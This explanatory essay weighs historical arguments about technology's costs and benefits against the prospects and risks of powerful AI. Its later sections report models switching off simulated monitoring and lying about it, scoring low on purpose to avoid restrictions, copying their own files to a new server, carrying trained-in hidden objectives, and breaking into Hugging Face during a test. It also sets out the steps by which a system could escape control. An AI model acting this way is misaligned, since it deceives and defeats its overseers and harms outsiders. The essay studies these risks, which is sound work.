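Wage figures also leave out disease. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Those averages include the many children who died, and Manchester's population was unusually young, so they exaggerate the gap. Even so, the higher wages in factory towns partly compensated workers for a much greater risk of early death.

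### Winners in the long run

Joel Mokyr of Northwestern University, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is among the best-known defenders of technology's long-run record. He argues that economic statistics understate the gains because they largely miss inventions such as anaesthesia and vaccination. Around 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before age five, compared with about one in twenty-five today. In a 2015 article, Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth traced two centuries of fear that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment. Such unemployment never happened, mainly because new products created jobs nobody had imagined.

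But Mokyr found little sign that British living standards improved before the mid-1840s. In a 1988 paper, he estimated living standards from how much sugar, tea and tobacco Britons consumed, since people usually buy more of these small luxuries when they can afford to. This method doesn't use a wage series or a price index for the whole economy, so it provides useful independent support for Engels' pause.

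### Displaced workers and their resistance

People opposed labour-saving machines long before there were factories. In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, told monks to keep copying books by hand because parchment would outlast printed paper. Trettien, in *Eisenstein 1983*, records Eisenstein's view that Trithemius also wanted to protect a kind of manual work that suited monks.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, examines this kind of resistance in *The Technology Trap* (2019). He distinguishes machines that replace workers from those that help them do more. Before the eighteenth century, rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared riots. British governments became much less willing to block them as merchants and manufacturers gained political influence. When the Luddites began smashing textile machines in 1811, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable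 by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them.

Cotton handloom weavers are the best-known casualties. They did well at first because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Then so many people took up weaving that pay fell, and the power loom took most of the remaining work. Their number in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850. Many of the lost jobs went to women and children in the mills, so a weaver of fifty couldn't simply move to a mill job.

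Frey thinks resistance was often reasonable, because many of the people who lost their trade did not live to see wages rise. He also argues that Britain industrialised first partly because its government overrode that resistance. If he is right, the long-run gains depended on stopping the people who lost out from blocking the machines, which makes it harder to say that society agreed to the trade-off. Britain could have kept the looms and compensated the weavers, but it mostly left the weavers to rely on poor relief.

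### Why workers eventually shared the gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize with him, argue that higher productivity raises wages only under two conditions. Technology must create useful new work for people instead of only replacing them, and workers must have enough power to claim part of the profit.

They describe many historical cases where one or both were missing. Medieval lords and monasteries kept much of the gain from better mills. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made the American South much richer but made slavery far more profitable. The number of enslaved Americans rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. They argue that conditions in Britain improved in the second half of the nineteenth century because railways and new industries created better jobs, while trade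 unions, factory laws and wider voting rights gave workers more power.

Allen's earlier model offers a rival explanation. It leaves out unions and elections, but its wages still stagnate and then rise much as Britain's did. The dates also support his explanation. Wages were rising by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, but most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and unions lacked secure legal status until 1871. These reforms came too late to have started the rise, though they may have helped to sustain it.

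The model's close fit to the years before 1860 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Allen chose its settings to match that period. Its fit to the later decades is better evidence, since it still follows the broad pattern there, though less closely. The model also covers only income. Investment could raise a mill worker's wage, but it took laws to keep young children out of the mills and public money to bring clean water to workers' streets. Acemoglu and Johnson are more persuasive about child labor and clean water than about when wages rose.

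Their argument also offers some reason for optimism. If institutions matter this much, a modern country with elections, pensions and public hospitals could share the gains from AI sooner than Britain shared the gains from steam. But if AI can do most of their jobs, workers could lose bargaining power, because strikes would put less pressure on employers who don't need them.

### Reasoning from past technologies to a new one

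Cowen imagines people today choosing the printing press again, but they inherited its benefits, and most of them would not exist if history had gone differently. A peasant whose village burned in 1635, during the Thirty Years' War, might have chosen differently.

An optimist can answer that very large numbers of ordinary people chose to move to the factory towns, although some had few other ways to earn a living. Printing also had early admirers. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* reports that Luther called it God's highest gift of grace, and First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* cites the English Protestant John Foxe, who also saw God's hand in it. Their praise is weaker evidence than the migration, because both men belonged to the movement that printing helped most.

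A more serious bias is that the worst-affected societies have few descendants to give their side. A survey of people whose ancestors owned guns and ocean-going ships would understate the harm those technologies did. In 1835, Māori with muskets arrived on a European ship at the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where the Moriori people had long renounced war. The newcomers killed or enslaved the Moriori, whose population fell from about 1,700 to about 100 within a few decades.

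Optimists reply that historians know about the Moriori and can count their losses. Even with such losses included, people across most of the world now live far longer than people did anywhere in 1800. This is a good answer for harms that leave somebody to record them, but not for human extinction, which no historian could ever have recorded. So the fact that every past technology left survivors is weak evidence that the next one will.

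Judging a technology by its effects over centuries can also hide a great deal of suffering. Britain clearly gained over two centuries, but for about two generations of that time workers' wages barely rose. Adding up gains and losses across the whole period treats a benefit to a weaver's great-grandchild as if it made up for the weaver's own loss.

The optimists' best reply is that Britain's population was growing quickly, and without better technology its workers' living standards might have fallen instead of stagnating. Ireland had much less industry, and about a million people died there in the famine of the 1840s. Cowen makes a similar point about printing, asking who needs a world of poverty, squalor and conquerors like Genghis Khan. If the realistic alternative was worse, Engels' pause was a disappointment for most workers rather than a net loss, though it was a net loss for the handloom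 weavers.

Finally, there are very few cases, such as fire, farming, printing and steam, so even a perfect record would prove little. Under a rule of probability from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after ten good outcomes in a row, the chance of a bad one next time is still one in twelve. The rule also assumes that the new case is like the old ones, which is what people dispute about AI. Uncertainty about the distant future also doesn't invalidate a specific warning. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* points out that engineers can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century.

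Optimists can enlarge the sample by counting thousands of lesser inventions, most of which did more good than harm. When some turned out badly, people eventually got rid of them. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, thirteen years after scientists first published a warning. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century, until 2021. In both cases the damage built up slowly enough for people to stop it before it became catastrophic.

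## The case that the benefits will be larger

Past technologies are weak evidence that AI will do more good than harm, so optimists also need reasons specific to AI. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, gave some of the most detailed ones in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what "powerful AI" could do if everything went right. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

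Optimists argue that AI will bring gains, chiefly better medicine and faster economic growth. They also point to the harms and risks of going without it: people die while they wait for cures, societies stay exposed to pandemics, and a hostile government might build powerful AI first.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The progress would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years.

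Amodei roughly estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks hundreds of such discoveries could be made if somebody saw the connection. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue those at the same time. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

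CRISPR is good evidence that biologists overlook useful ideas. But Amodei's list contains only ideas that worked, so it can't show how many equally clever ones failed in the laboratory. Also, ten times as many major discoveries wouldn't necessarily make medicine advance ten times as fast. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half doesn't speed up. If the two halves add together, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs both halves, as in the weak-links model, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Ten years would then bring between 18 and 55 years of progress.

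Amodei accepts that AI would speed up some stages of medicine much more than others:

| Stage | How AI could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Choosing better experiments and finding links between known results | Growing cells takes days or weeks, and animal experiments take months |
| Trials | Designing drugs that work so well that a small trial can prove it | Some effects on people take years or decades to appear |
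| Approval | Replacing some tests with simulations | Regulators have to accept the new methods and handle many more drugs |
| Delivery | Planning vaccination campaigns and designing vaccines that need one dose | Corruption, weak institutions and distrust |

In 2024 Amodei was not very worried that clinical trials would cause long delays. He argued that they are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug prolongs life by a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of a drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and Amodei assumed that future drugs could take about a year.

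But smaller trials aren't always shorter. Testing a drug against ageing would take decades unless researchers found an early sign that it was working, such as a change in the blood. Even then, a drug can improve such a sign without making anyone live longer.

Amodei sounds more worried in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer predictions of a drug's correct dose or toxicity, so that companies can use these methods as soon as they work.

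But his timetable has not changed. In 2024 he wrote that on an aggressive schedule the whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which gives the same dates. At the usual speed, a drug that enters the pipeline in early 2027 will come out in 2034 or 2035. The forecast therefore depends on much faster approval, which AI companies can't bring about themselves.

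Two of the predictions also go further than the trends Amodei cites for them. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. Much of that rise came from fewer children dying. If four in ten people die in infancy and everyone else lives to 65, life expectancy is 39. If only one in 25 die in infancy, it is 62, even though adults live no longer than before. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would need different methods, so the earlier rise is little evidence of whether those methods will work.

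Even if progress fell far short of his forecast, the benefit would be enormous. If AI brought 18 years of medical progress in ten, many people would survive diseases that would otherwise have killed them.

### Thirty years of faster growth

Small differences in growth become very large over a generation. The table starts from an income of $40,000 per person.

| Growth per person, a year | Years to double | Income after 30 years | Compared with the start |
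|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $72,000 | 1.8 times |
| 3.5% | 20 | $112,000 | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 7 | $698,000 | 17.4 times |

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for over a century. The economists in Karger's survey expected total output to grow by 3.5% a year if AI progress was rapid. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats the suggestion that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year is possible.

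Cowen has defended growth on moral grounds, notably in *Stubborn Attachments*, and compounding helps explain the appeal of such arguments. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2% makes people 55% richer after 30 years and more than four times as rich after a century. Anyone who cares as much about future people as about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to want faster growth, even if it requires some sacrifice now. Higher incomes also pay for hospitals, schools and clean water, as well as what people buy for themselves.

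Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. A common assumption is that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's welfare. Over 30 years, income doubles about four times at 10% annual growth and a little less than once at 2%. By this measure, the faster rate produces about five times as large a gain in welfare, although it leaves people almost ten times as rich as the slower rate would.

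The moral argument also assumes that people share in the growth. Amodei calls rapid growth a "double-edged sword" because he thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a prediction he first made in 2025. In his policy essay, he describes the danger as an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". In such an economy, average income could rise as it does in the table while most people's incomes hardly rose. Amodei proposes wage insurance, which would make up the lost salary when people have to take a lower-paid job, and, if demand for labour fell permanently, a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. Rapid growth would make both much easier to afford, but legislators would still have to pass the taxes.

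### What a year's delay could cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Opponents of slowing AI can argue that a delay could likewise make cures come too late for people who are ill today.

Suppose a disease kills ten million people a year, and AI leads to a treatment that eventually prevents 95% of those deaths. If the treatment arrives a year earlier, it saves 9.5 million more people. This holds however slowly the treatment spreads, because an earlier start moves the whole roll-out forward by a year. Other assumptions matter a great deal:

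| Assumption | People saved by a year's faster AI progress |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 9.5 million |
| Only half of patients ever get the treatment | 4.8 million |
| There is only a 50% chance that AI produces it | 4.8 million on average |
| Deaths have already fallen by 2% a year for 20 years | 6.3 million |
| A year's progress in AI brings the treatment forward by only three months | 2.4 million |
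| All four together | 0.4 million |

The result can therefore shrink more than twentyfold without any extreme assumptions. Even 400,000 people is a very large number for one disease, and AI might help with many diseases at once.

Counting lives also doesn't show how much time each person gains. If the 9.5 million patients in the basic case each lived ten more years, they would gain 95 million years of life in total, compared with 2.4 million if they each lived three more months, as with many of today's cancer drugs.

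The last assumption in the table is probably the most important for policy. Scientists can keep using existing models even if the training of new ones slows. Research is also only one cause of delay. If regulators cut a pipeline of seven or eight years to five, patients would get treatments two or three years sooner. That is more time than they would lose if AI research slowed by a year and the whole delay carried over to medicine.

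Amodei now wants to slow AI development, despite his father's death. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He is willing to delay cures because he thinks the risk has grown.

Critics want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would deprive patients of whatever medical benefits require AI of that kind. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system and has already helped biologists. But Amodei's forecast is about AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing new methods, and a ban might rule out much of that.

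### Protection against pandemics and other dangers

Cowen argues that AI could help against other existential risks. Disease is perhaps the clearest example. Scientists can in principle adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus quickly, and Amodei expects AI to extend such methods to nearly all natural infections. He thinks regulators should have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. In a fast-moving pandemic, a seven-month delay could mean that most people catch the virus before a vaccine arrives.

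But the same knowledge of biology could help somebody make a virus. Amodei expects serious biological risks from AI soon, and notes that attackers may have a strong advantage. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. The order of events therefore matters as much as the total effect. People become safer if AI brings better vaccines and early-warning systems first, but they could become much less safe if it makes pathogens easier to design before those defences exist, even if the defences would have been excellent ten years later.

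The argument is stronger for dangers that nobody is deliberately causing. AI could lower the cost of clean energy or of removing carbon from the air, and no adversary would adapt in response. Amodei lists both, though he adds that technology is only part of the problem. He also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. That may well be true, but it doesn't count as a net benefit, since people would not need the defence if nobody had built the dangerous systems.

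### Rivalry between states

Cowen feared in 2023 that China would shape AI if America waited. Amodei makes a more detailed version of this argument. He thinks a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind could be like "World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen". He also fears that an autocracy could use AI to watch all its citizens and suppress dissent permanently. He therefore wants democracies to get powerful AI first, share chips among themselves and deny them to their adversaries. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within that time.

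If he is right about what AI could do, it matters a great deal who has it. But this is an argument about who should build AI, and it gives a government a reason to hurry even if everyone would be better off without the technology. If two countries would both prefer to go slowly, but each thinks the worst outcome is for the other to win, both will race and end up with the faster, more dangerous development that neither wanted.

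Amodei wants his company, Anthropic, near the front of the field so that its safety practices put pressure on competitors to match them, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too. He thinks the influence on competitors' safety practices doesn't justify this, because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate".

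A large lead ought to reduce the pressure, since the leader can use some of it to work on safety. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto judges that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down, as long as China does not overtake America and its allies. But Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of decisions about governing the technology.

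These reactions support the objection that rivalry drives haste, since neither government treated America's lead as a reason for caution. They also point to a conflict in Amodei's plan to deny China advanced chips and eventually agree with China on a safe pace. The restrictions may give America something to bargain with, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind.

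### Results so far

The evidence for these benefits is strongest where people can check the result quickly. The best example is AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' shapes much better than the physics-based models researchers had spent decades building. Its creators won a Nobel prize in 2024. Knowing a protein's shape can help scientists design a drug, but most of the work of developing a treatment comes after that.

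Mathematics has moved faster. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. By September, Alberto cited "the Navier-Stokes solution" as the best sign of how far the leading American companies had pulled ahead. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long struggled to determine whether their solutions always behave well. Other mathematicians or proof-checking software must verify every step before such a claim is established, but it doesn't then need years of testing in patients. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can reason well, but much weaker evidence that cures will arrive soon.

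The large gains in medicine are still forecasts. Amodei writes in his policy essay that faster drug discovery seems likely, but that nobody knows exactly how AI will bring it about.

Ordinary users may already be benefiting in ways that economic statistics miss. Amodei says his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy and felt her doctors weren't giving her the answers she needed. She found that Claude had a better bedside manner and was better at diagnosing the problem. Help like this could be worth a great deal if it is common. But we can't tell from one case how often chatbots give patients good advice or mislead them, and this one comes from the head of the company that makes Claude.

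### Whether the gains would reach poor countries

Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and healthier but did little for poor ones. He is less confident about preventing this than about curing disease, because economies depend on institutions and people's choices as well as good ideas.

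He is most hopeful about health. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Health campaigns have eradicated smallpox and cut polio and Guinea worm disease to very few cases a year, so they can work in very poor places. Technology can also make campaigns easier. For example, a one-dose malaria vaccine would require only one visit per person, whereas treatment is needed every time someone catches the disease.

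Polio is also a warning, since people have had good vaccines against it for about seventy years and still haven't eradicated it. To reach the poorest patients, a new treatment has to be cheap to make and simple to store. Somebody has to pay for it, local clinics have to deliver it, and people have to trust it enough to accept it. AI might help design the treatment and plan its delivery, but it can't supply the money or the trust.

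Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At 20% a year, an income of $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If total output grew at that rate while the population grew by 2.5% a year, income per person would be about $9,700 after ten years.

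The best precedent Amodei cites for his dream scenario is the growth of several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century, which was half as fast, at about 10% a year. Those economies grew partly by exporting manufactured goods. Amodei mentions that countries that haven't yet industrialised could find this harder to do if robots in rich countries make the same goods more cheaply. He stresses that the dream scenario is a goal and would not happen by default.

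His plan for international rivalry also makes access harder. He wants the democratic coalition to offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support, and to put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. That might persuade some governments, but a sick child in a country whose government refused would wait longer for the same medicine. The humanitarian case for AI applies to that child as much as to any other, so a coalition that took it seriously would have to share vaccines and treatments with everyone and bargain with something else.

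### Who makes the case

Many of the people who describe these benefits would profit from them. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his second essay on pacing eleven days later. A company's shares are worth more if investors believe its technology will cure most diseases. Warnings can also help a company, because they make its products sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Alberto notes that some readers saw the September essay as marketing before the share sale, though he chose to take Amodei at his word.

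Amodei recognised the problem in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies can "come off like propagandists" when they talk about the benefits. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This reduces his financial motive but doesn't remove it, and most people also want their life's work to turn out well. Effective accelerationists, who are even more optimistic, also have a following in the industry.

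A person's stake in the answer is a good reason to ask them for evidence, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei tends to assert that AI will turn out well instead of arguing for it. The complaint is fair to the opening of the November essay but less fair to the 2024 essay, which gives reasons biologists and economists can examine.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Amodei, the CEO, says the delay will be longer if the company isn't satisfied with its security by January. The delay suggests that he means what he writes about the risks, but it isn't evidence that he is right about the cures.

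## Harms that earlier technologies did not threaten

Europe rebuilt after its wars of religion, and British wages eventually rose. Many AI safety researchers doubt that people could recover in the same way from the worst harms AI might cause, because those harms could be worldwide and permanent. They also point out that a printing press does nothing until somebody operates it, whereas an AI agent can take steps towards a goal that its operators never considered.

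Technology posed worldwide dangers before AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive technology, thinking mostly of nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate. He argued that societies had once absorbed the effects of new technology by spreading over more territory, but that these effects now reached the whole Earth. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes up this argument and adds that AI could bring such dangers much sooner.

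In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare competition over AI with past arms races. In both, a country can fall behind its rival or stumble into war. They think the new danger is that everyone could lose control of the technology.

### Two replies to Cowen

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts much of Cowen's case, including that the calm may be ending and that the good will probably outweigh the bad by a wide margin. He is optimistic because he thinks people can solve the problems AI creates, but he doesn't think they can ignore them.

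Because Cowen prefers historical reasoning to long chains of argument, Aschenbrenner argues from history. He expects AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever built, because its owner would in effect have 100 million of the world's best researchers to work on anything, including biological weapons. He concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that whoever builds such a weapon must be able to control it. He illustrates the need for control with an early Cold War story in which stray geese nearly set off America's nuclear warning systems.

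Nobody yet knows how to control AGI reliably, but Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve this if they put far more effort into it. He proposes a programme like the one that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Independent auditors would test powerful models, and companies would withhold any model that could cause a catastrophe until it passed safety checks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years.

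His best argument against Cowen's agnosticism is that some people foresaw how quickly AI would advance after 2022, when Cowen said that predictions of AGI arriving soon made his head hurt. Many of these people were building the systems and were also worried about controlling them. Their record is good evidence that some things about AI are predictable. But they had extended a trend they could measure, which is easier than predicting how systems that don't exist yet will behave.

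Mowshowitz's reply to Cowen is more pessimistic. He agrees that printing and nearly every other invention did more good than harm, and in 2023 he was willing to say the same of the AI models of the day. He thinks the pattern held because people always directed the tools, so it would end once AI became more capable than people. Such systems would be faster than people and easy to copy, and somebody would give them ambitious goals. Because control over resources and events helps with almost any ambitious goal, he expects people to lose control of the future by default.

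Cowen distrusts arguments like this because they have many steps. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about a third. Mowshowitz replies that his conclusion does not depend on any one scenario. He says that when people first used fire, someone could have made a similarly broad prediction that humans would come to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals.

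He also argues that if we know as little about the future as Cowen says, we should be alarmed, because most of the ways the universe could be arranged contain nothing people value. This argument is weaker, because developers don't pick AI systems at random. They train them on human writing and correct much of the bad behaviour they see. How reassuring this is depends on whether a system that behaves well in training will also behave well afterwards.

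### Systems that pursue unintended goals

For a system to escape human control, several things have to happen:

1. Training produces a system whose goal differs from the one its developers intended.
2. The system becomes able to carry out long plans and evade the people and software that monitor it.
3. Somebody gives it access to important things, such as money, cloud computing or a power grid.
4. It uses that access to pursue its goal and keeps going when people try to stop it.

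There is good evidence for the first step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

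The evidence for the second step is mixed. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower on tests of ability when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

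Researchers set up many of these situations on purpose, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. One model copied what it was told were its own files to a new server, but models could not reliably do everything needed to keep themselves running on outside computers, such as passing identity checks. The report concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control.

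The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious because it happened outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models broke in during a test, and no criminal had told them to. The incident shows that an AI system can harm outsiders while working on an ordinary task, and that testing a powerful model is dangerous if the barriers around it fail.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over. The models were seemingly pursuing only a better test result, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is only partly reassuring, because a more capable system could do far more damage in pursuit of an equally trivial goal. Known incidents may also be unrepresentative, since a system that hid its actions well would be less likely to be detected.

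The fourth step is the hardest for a rogue system. It would need electricity, chips and repairs for months or years while much of the world was trying to shut it down. Today people run the power stations and build the chips, so they could cut off its supplies. That protection would weaken if companies handed this work to AI and robots, as they would in the industrial explosion MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

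### Wider access to weapons of mass destruction

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants could help cause a catastrophe. Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. If such a group had an extremely powerful system, the system's obedience would increase the danger.

Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, simple procedures that would let a few ordinary people do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects that someone will eventually find one, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. He admits that his expectation rests partly on a physicist's intuition about how much destructive power remains undiscovered in nature. He notes that the American admiral William Leahy said the atomic bomb would never go off, despite being an expert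 on explosives.

Biological weapons are the most immediate concern. An attacker would have to want mass death, learn enough from AI, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work correctly and make a pathogen that spreads faster than defenders can respond. AI is already strong on knowledge. One OpenAI model outscored 94% of experts on questions about troubleshooting virology lab work. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

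Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps beginners with practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with some safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that resemble stages in producing a virus.

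| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for completing all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The forecast came from specialists and superforecasters, who greatly overestimated how well both groups would do. Neither difference in the actual results was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

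The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But newer models may be more useful, and a trained biologist is better at spotting bad advice and asking the right questions.

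Even a small effect could matter if many people tried. Suppose 1,000 people attempt to make a weapon and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 1.4%, and if it also leads three times as many people to try, it rises to about 4%. The trial could measure only the effect on each attempt's chance of success.

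For now, the practical work of making a weapon is probably the greatest obstacle for attackers. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. AI would remove much of that obstacle if an attacker could hand the work to an automated laboratory, so operators of such laboratories have good reason to check their customers.

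### Seizure of power by a small group

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group would no longer need so many people to cooperate.

To seize power with AI, a group would first have to control the most capable AI, perhaps because its members ran a leading company or a government. It would then have to put that AI in charge of enough weapons, computer systems and public offices to overpower everyone else before they could organise. It could then use AI to watch the population and put down resistance. Past dictatorships often ended when the ruler died or the army changed sides, but AI enforcers would not die or change sides.

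A takeover might begin in secret if someone with access to a model's training gave it a hidden objective, so that systems an army bought would serve that person in a crisis. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but nobody has shown that such tampering would work in practice. Some experts expect ordinary security measures to prevent it, while others think hidden objectives will be harder to find in more capable models.

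One country could also use superintelligent AI to dominate the others. Some analysts fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would let a country destroy that rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. Others think spies would soon steal the leading country's technology.

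Even if Fearon is right, a government that feared losing its nuclear forces might attack first in a crisis. Governments can count a rival's missiles and aircraft but cannot reliably measure its AI, so two countries could both believe they would win a war.

A group's chance of taking over probably depends most on whether its lead is large enough. If several companies and countries have similar systems, anyone who misuses one will face opponents armed with the others. The plan to let one careful company or country get far ahead, which Aschenbrenner supports for countries, would weaken this protection. A large lead may leave time for safety work, but it also gives the leader more power to abuse.

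### Gradual loss of human influence

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a route to disaster that needs neither a hostile machine nor an ambitious dictator. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they have always depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

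AI could slowly remove this dependence. Companies would replace workers with AI because their competitors were doing so, and governments would replace officials to save money. As people earned less and did less of the work, they would have less power to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. Companies that employed hardly anyone could then press governments for rules that suited them, and AI-written media could make the changes seem normal. By the time most people objected, they might no longer be able to reverse the changes.

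So far the evidence consists of small effects on individuals. In one study, after three months of using AI to help find tumours, doctors became about 6% worse at finding them without it. In another, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested. AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, now have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, but others find that companions reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

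These findings show that people can come to rely on AI and may lose some skills, but are far from showing that humanity could lose its influence over governments and economies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such society-wide effects as highly speculative, and total employment has not fallen in the way this route to losing influence requires.

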